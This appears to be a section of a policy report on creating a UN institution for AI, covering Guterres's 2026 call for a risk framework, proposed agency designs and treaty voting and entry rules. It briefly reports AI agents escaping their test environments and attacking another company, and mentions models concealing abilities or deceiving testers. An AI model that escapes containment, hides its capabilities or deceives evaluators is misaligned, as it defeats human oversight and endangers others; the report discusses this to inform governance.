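Nabil, who worked at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank, concluded that the UN should not create an AI agency without a specific mandate. Autonomous weapons, facial recognition and poor countries' access to AI are problems of arms control, human rights and development, and the UN already has institutions for each. He thought a single agency would struggle to manage its members' competing priorities. He also argued that governments could agree on the danger of nuclear proliferation much more easily than on the long-run risks of AI.

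The Biden administration made a similar case in its 2024 paper. It suggested that the Food and Agriculture Organization look at AI and food security, and the World Meteorological Organization at AI and weather forecasting. Officials at ITU and UNESCO told diplomats that they already did what Gill was proposing. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but they were partly right. UNESCO had published its ethics recommendation in 2021, and ITU had hosted a yearly AI meeting since before then.

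This argument is convincing for AI in farming, medicine or aviation. An aviation agency knows far more about aircraft than a new, general AI agency would, so the AI agency would have to duplicate that expertise or defer to the aviation agency.

It works much less well for the general-purpose models themselves. Before a developer releases a new model, someone has to find out whether it can help a terrorist make a pathogen and whether it can conceal its abilities during a test. No UN agency has this task, which falls outside fields such as food, weather and telecommunications. The Advisory Body found that many UN entities touch on AI but that none of their mandates covers it comprehensively. The condition the United States set in 2024, that someone should first show a gap in what the agencies can do, therefore looks easier to meet now.

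Nabil's argument about monitoring has also become less convincing for the most advanced models. He argued that AI developers would be hard to monitor because the barriers to entry were much lower than in nuclear technology. For these models the barriers have turned out to be high, as the concentration of computing power in two countries suggests. His point about disagreement over the risks remains more convincing, and he allowed that some complex issues might eventually need a new UN institution.

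### Ranking the obstacles

How much each obstacle matters depends on the kind of agency.

| Obstacle | An agency that studies, trains and advises | An agency that inspects developers |
|---|---|---|
| State interest | Moderate: the United States would probably stay out but could not block it | Decisive: the countries that host the developers would have to consent |
| Unsettled task | Serious: members want different services from it | Serious: governments have not agreed on what inspectors should look for |
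| Money | Moderate: it would depend on donors while the UN is short of cash | Minor: willing members could easily afford it |
| The Secretary-General's lack of power | Minor: a majority of the Assembly could create it | Minor: he could not supply the consent it needs |

The biggest obstacle to the inspectorate that Guterres first seemed to have in mind is the interests of states, followed by the lack of agreement on its task, then money, and finally his missing mandate. For a modest agency, the biggest obstacle is probably the lack of agreement on its task, because the main opponent has no veto in the General Assembly.

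The best-supported part of this ranking is that the missing mandate matters least. Member states have always had the power to create an agency, and each time they used it for AI, they created something weaker than an agency. The evidence for where money ranks is also fairly good, though a longer cash crisis could still close institutions that most governments want to keep.

The order of the top two obstacles is less certain, because each makes the other worse. A government that does not want inspectors has no reason to help define their job, and it can then cite the undefined job as a respectable reason to refuse them. The history of the IAEA suggests putting interest first, since the superpowers agreed on a very contentious task once they both wanted the agency. The American paper of 2024 suggests the opposite, because the Biden administration took AI safety seriously and still objected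 that nobody had shown what a new body was for, though that objection may have been only a polite refusal.

The dialogue between the United States and China may help settle this question. If the two governments agree on what counts as an AI incident and how to report one, they will have defined a task that an international agency could take over. If they then refuse to share that task with other countries, it will be hard to blame the refusal on confusion about what an agency would do.

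## What do these limits mean for the design of a new AI institution?

At the end of the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A UN News report carried by allAfrica described a softer request from the same event, for states to "begin discussions", which one meeting in 2027 would satisfy. Guterres had five weeks left in office and could not hold states to the stricter request.

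According to allAfrica, the framework would cover safety standards, testing, transparency and independent oversight of the most advanced models, and would help countries that could not apply these measures on their own. Xinhua reported that Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that companies that build AI must be held accountable, as the makers of aircraft and medicines had been.

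States still have to choose the framework's legal form, name an overseer and decide which models count as advanced. They may not need identical laws. According to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), Guterres asked for comparable evaluations and common terminology but accepted that national approaches would differ. Governments can agree on much of this shared measurement and terminology without a treaty.

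| What Guterres asked for | Quickest route | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms and comparable tests | Agreement at the Global Dialogue, using the scientific panel's evidence | National laws that refer to the agreed tests |
| Openness about incidents and near misses | Voluntary reports to a forum or a club | A treaty that obliges states to notify one another |
| Basic transparency from developers | Company pledges | National laws, which a treaty can oblige states to pass |
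| Independent evaluation and oversight | National AI safety institutes, with the developer's agreement | A treaty that includes the countries hosting the developers, or a Security Council decision |
| Support for poorer countries | Donations to a fund | Compulsory contributions under a treaty or the UN budget |

Some of the quick routes already exist. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a G7 scheme in which companies publish reports on how they follow a voluntary code of conduct, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that the Security Council has an informal group of experts on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November 2026. The group cannot order anything, but Council members can use it to follow AI incidents.

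Oversight is the part states are least likely to deliver within a year, because it needs the consent of the countries where AI developers work.

### The Advisory Body's conditions for an agency

In 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence considered an agency with oversight powers. It decided not to recommend one, partly because states did not want to pay for it, but used the last pages of its report to discuss what might change that decision.

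The Body was wary of copying an existing agency. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, many of them under state control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. The Body expected AI weapons to be neither. Civil aviation has a clear boundary with military aviation and a long-established network of national regulators, and general-purpose AI has no such boundary. The Body therefore advised starting from functions and listed six that an agency might have:

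- setting standards and norms for AI safety
- monitoring systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights
- receiving and investigating reports of incidents and misuse
- verifying that states comply with their obligations
- coordinating emergency responses and remedies after an incident
- promoting cooperation on peaceful uses

These functions need very different levels of consent from states. An office with a few dozen staff could receive incident reports next year if governments chose to send them, but nobody can verify compliance until states have accepted obligations.

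The Body also suggested reconsidering an agency if there were a prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain, if systems were deployed that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, or if there were any sign of emerging "superintelligence". It said superintelligence was absent from the systems of 2024.

The incidents of 2026 are most relevant to the containment threshold. The Center on International Cooperation recounted how OpenAI's agents left their test environments in July and attacked another company. Since the Body wrote only of a "prospect", a government could reasonably argue that AI has crossed this threshold. Another could reply that one developer's failure to contain its agents does not show that nobody can contain them. Neither this attack nor the intrusion into an Australian government database meets the traceability threshold, because both were traced to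 OpenAI. AI has become much more capable since 2024, but the Body gave no test for superintelligence, so governments could argue about that threshold indefinitely.

A more practical weakness is that nobody has the job of applying the thresholds. The Body wanted experts to keep watch and suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question for its quarterly digests. When the Assembly created the panel, it left out both the digests and any duty to give early warnings. The Body had warned that a response might come too late if states waited for a threat to emerge.

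A future agreement could fix this with a procedural trigger. If the panel found, for instance, that an AI system had escaped its developer's control and caused damage in another country, governments would have to meet within 60 days. They could still decide not to act, which makes the trigger easier to accept, but they would have to make that decision publicly.

### Four designs

Researchers were proposing AI institutions before the Advisory Body met. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) described four: a commission to build expert consensus, an organization to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project on safety research. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed the literature and sorted the proposals into seven models according to what each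 institution would do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an expectation that AI will end up with a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions, rather than a single agency.

Because the Secretary-General's powers are limited, whose agreement an institution needs before it can start matters as much as what the institution will do. The starting times below are rough estimates based on the precedents.

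| Design | Who must consent | Who is left out | How soon it could start | What it could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forum that the General Assembly creates and expands | A majority of the members voting | No state, though some may stay away | About a year | Nothing, beyond publicity and pressure from other members |
| A framework treaty with later protocols | Each party, for the treaty and again for each protocol | States that don't ratify | Two to four years for the framework | Whatever the protocols contain |
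| A small founding group, open to others | The founders, who must include the United States and China if it is to inspect the leading developers | Nearly every country at first | Months, once the founders agree | Inspection of members, and trade restrictions on outsiders |
| New duties for an existing agency | The agency's members, under its own rules | States outside the agency | One or two years, or months after a disaster | Standards and reporting, with inspection only under a separate treaty |

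The General Assembly could turn the Global Dialogue into a standing forum when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. Governments could review one another's AI policies there, as they already review one another's human rights records, and collect voluntary reports of AI incidents.

A weak forum can later become the place where states negotiate something stronger. The UN Environment Programme began in 1972 as a subsidiary organ of the Assembly with a governing council of 58 states. For years, the United States resisted proposals in the council for a treaty on mercury pollution. It dropped its opposition in February 2009, weeks after a change of president, and the council promptly agreed to start negotiations. States adopted the treaty in 2013. The Programme had assessed the science and kept mercury on governments' agenda, so negotiations could start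 quickly once American opposition ended, although the Programme had not overcome that opposition itself.

*A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the UN's own university, argued that the UN should take a leading role because separate national and regional efforts risk leaving gaps and duplicating one another. It also warned that regional organizations might oppose a global scheme that ignored their priorities. An Assembly forum could make such opposition less likely by giving the African Union and similar organizations a formal part in its work.

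A framework treaty contains general duties and a procedure for adding stricter protocols. The usual example is the 1992 climate convention, which states supplemented with the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues from climate policy that AI needs a "dynamically updated governance model" supported by science. Climate policy is also a warning, because emissions continued to rise for decades after states signed the convention.

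The ozone treaties are stronger evidence for this design. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 did not restrict any chemicals. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and by September 1987 governments had agreed on a protocol with binding cuts. They already had a treaty to attach it to when the hole was reported. An AI framework could likewise start by requiring states only to share information and meet regularly. They could then negotiate a protocol on inspection if the evidence of danger became strong enough.

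The drawback is that a government can join the framework and refuse every protocol it finds burdensome. The United States ratified the climate convention but never the Kyoto Protocol. The Council of Europe's AI convention already resembles a framework treaty. It requires each party to carry out its principles through domestic law, and it takes effect after only five ratifications, including three by Council members, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

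The most detailed recent proposals start with a small founding group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Those two countries would hold the only initial seats on its executive council. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Other countries would join for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under the threat of sanctions.

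Scher and colleagues explained why two countries could start the coalition but not complete it. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Their agreement therefore has to cover every country, although most would have no part in designing it. Nobody could keep more than 16 of the chips that were standard for advanced AI in 2025, together worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. A university in Nairobi with 20 such chips would have to follow a rule that the United States and China could change without consulting Kenya.

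In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a slower start. National AI safety institutes would first test models, strengthen their existing network and develop common safeguards through the AI summits. An international agency would then begin monitoring compliance and try out inspections of data centres. A separate agreement would allow only countries that met the agency's standards to import the most advanced chips. The threat of losing access to these chips is credible because many of the steps in making them are each performed by only one to three companies, while each good under the main nuclear export controls has six to 59 manufacturers. Belfield acknowledged that his plan would be much less appealing if better algorithms let developers use far fewer chips.

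*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed something similar with a clearer role for governments. An international organization would certify whole countries and leave each government to regulate its own companies. Members could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries specialized hardware. Aviation already works somewhat like this. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator decided that Mexico's oversight fell short of ICAO's standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023. No international inspector had to enter an airline's office. But the method worked because Mexico badly needed the American market, and it would put much less pressure on the United States.

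*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that proposals like Belfield's rely on tools that are not ready for official use, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model. This is a good reason to fund the tools now, but a weaker reason to postpone an agreement, since inspectors can count chips and question staff without them. Relying on those methods would, however, make the system more intrusive and easier to deceive.

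States could also give the work to an agency they already have. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, they used the IAEA to negotiate a convention that obliges a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. They adopted it that September, and it took effect in October. The IAEA supplied the staff, the meeting place and the technical knowledge, and the convention needed only three countries' consent to take effect.

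This is the most useful precedent for AI incidents. A duty to report is much lighter than a duty to admit inspectors, and every state gains from hearing about other countries' accidents. Reporting would not prevent an accident, however. A government also cannot report what a company has hidden from it, so states would need national laws requiring companies to report incidents. AI also lacks an obvious equivalent of the IAEA. The International Telecommunication Union has long experience with technical standards, but it was not designed to investigate a model that deceives its testers.

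States could combine these designs. The Center on International Cooperation described AI governance in 2026 as developing at three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow arrangement between the United States and China on incidents, and the UN's universal processes, where these efforts might eventually come together. For example, a wider treaty could adopt the US-China definition of an incident. This would be quick, but the definition would probably leave out incidents that embarrass both countries.

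### Voting rules that protect a minority without giving everyone a veto

A treaty can set a voting rule between unanimity and a simple majority. Several existing agreements give the most affected states extra protection while still allowing decisions that some members oppose.

The Montreal Protocol uses a double majority. Its parties can tighten the limits on a chemical they already control if the change wins two thirds of the votes, including those of a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other parties. The change then binds every party without a new ratification. In practice the parties have decided by consensus, but negotiators know that a vote is possible.

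Suppose an AI treaty had 60 members, six of which hosted large AI data centres. A new safety rule might need 40 votes in all, including four from the six hosts. No host could block a rule alone, but any three could, and the hosts would need at least 34 other members to pass one. If the hosts' votes were instead weighted by computing power, with shares like those of 2025, the United States would hold about three quarters of the total and have a veto by itself.

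The IAEA's board has 35 members. Each year the outgoing board designates 13, mainly the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 with regard to regional balance. The board decides most questions by simple majority, and no member has a veto. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. An AI agency could similarly reserve seats for the countries with leading AI developers and elect the rest, so that those countries would always have a seat but could be outvoted. On a two-member council, such as the one Scher and colleagues proposed, either member could presumably block any decision.

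Powerful states may not accept the risk of being outvoted. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines who should control the rules built into AI chips to enforce an agreement automatically. If states share 100 votes and a change needs 75, a country needs 26 to block it alone. The paper predicts that major states would demand enough votes to do this, because the others could otherwise combine to slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses, or force a leading country to share its technology. Smaller countries would probably welcome a majority's power over a single state, which the paper says some people would see as a desirable check on concentrated power.

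Under an opt-out procedure, a decision binds every member that does not reject it in time. The World Health Assembly can adopt health regulations by vote, including rules on reporting outbreaks. The United States rejected the Assembly's 2024 amendments to these regulations, but they took effect for most other members in September 2025. The same procedure would let an AI agency update its reporting rules without waiting for dozens of parliaments to approve them. But silence counts as consent, so a country could be bound because its understaffed ministry missed the deadline.

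States can put lasting duties in a treaty and technical details in an annex that is easier to change. For example, ICAO's council of 36 states adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. The standards take effect unless a majority of all members objects, and a country that cannot meet one must say so.

AI needs such annexes more than aviation does. In 2024 Belfield reported that 10²⁶ operations had become the usual threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. A year later Scher and colleagues proposed a ban starting at runs a hundred times smaller. They had a different aim, but they also expected better algorithms to make models of a given size more capable over time. If the treaty itself contained the threshold, every change to it would need a new round of ratifications.

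A government that ratifies a treaty with such rules accepts that it may lose some votes. How many governments ratify will depend partly on which decisions the treaty leaves to voting.

### Who can stop a treaty from taking effect?

Treaty drafters also have to decide when the treaty takes effect, and this choice can create a veto even if the voting rules don't.

A few countries can keep a treaty from taking effect if it requires ratification by a fixed list of states. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. India objected to being on the list and blocked consensus on the text in Geneva, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. More than 170 countries have since ratified it, but it is still not in force because nine of the 44 have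 not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. The nine include the United States, China, India and Russia, which ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The Paris climate agreement could take effect once it had at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and no particular country had to be among them. States adopted it in December 2015, and it took effect in November 2016.

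Suppose 64 countries negotiate a treaty on inspecting AI data centres. Country A has 50 per cent of the group's computing power, B has 25 per cent, C has 10 per cent and D has 5 per cent. The other 60 countries share the remaining 10 per cent. One of them, E, has only 0.1 per cent, but its diplomats have been active in the negotiations, and it would be on any list of 20 important states.

| Rule for taking effect | Possible without A? | Without B? | Without C? | Without E? |
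|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 named states | No | No | No | No |
| 40 countries with 55% of computing power | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 40 countries with 80% of computing power | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any 20 countries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The test-ban rule gives each of the 20 named states a veto, so state E could delay the treaty for decades, perhaps to win a concession on an unrelated issue.

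Under the Paris rule, a country has a veto if the other countries' combined share is below the threshold for the treaty to take effect. If the threshold is 55 per cent, A has a veto because its 50 per cent share leaves only 50 per cent for the others. B has only 25 per cent and no veto, so the treaty could take effect without covering B's laboratories. But A might refuse to ratify because B, its main rival, had not, and then the treaty would never take effect.

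Raising the requirement to 80 per cent gives vetoes to A and B and to no other single country. This suits an inspection treaty, which would achieve little if either stayed out. Smaller countries could also block the treaty together. If 25 of them stayed out, only 39 would remain, one short of the 40 required, even though those 25 might have only about 4 per cent of the computing power.

A threshold can also give a country a veto that nobody planned. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by industrialized countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States produced about 36 per cent and Russia about 17. Neither could block the protocol alone, but once the United States refused to ratify it, the others could not reach 55 per cent without Russia. Russia ratified in November 2004, after the EU agreed to terms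 for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

The real shares for 2025 are 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, so a 55 per cent rule would give only the United States a veto. To make China's ratification necessary as well, the requirement would have to be above 85 per cent. At 88 per cent, the treaty would need both countries, and would need others only to reach the minimum number of parties.

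Computing power is harder to count than emissions, because governments do not regularly report it and companies treat much of it as secret. The treaty's drafters would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts towards the United States' share or that of the country where it stands. They would need to measure the shares as of a set date, as the Kyoto Protocol did, or a country could gain or lose a veto while others were ratifying.

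An agreement on reporting incidents does not need such a threshold. It could start with three countries, as the nuclear accident convention did, and become more useful as others joined. If states put reporting and inspection in one treaty, the stricter entry rule would delay both, which is a good reason to use separate treaties or protocols.

A blocked treaty can still produce a working institution. The states that signed the nuclear test ban treaty set up a commission in Vienna to prepare for it. Its network of about 300 monitoring stations has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but the commission cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected test until the treaty takes effect.
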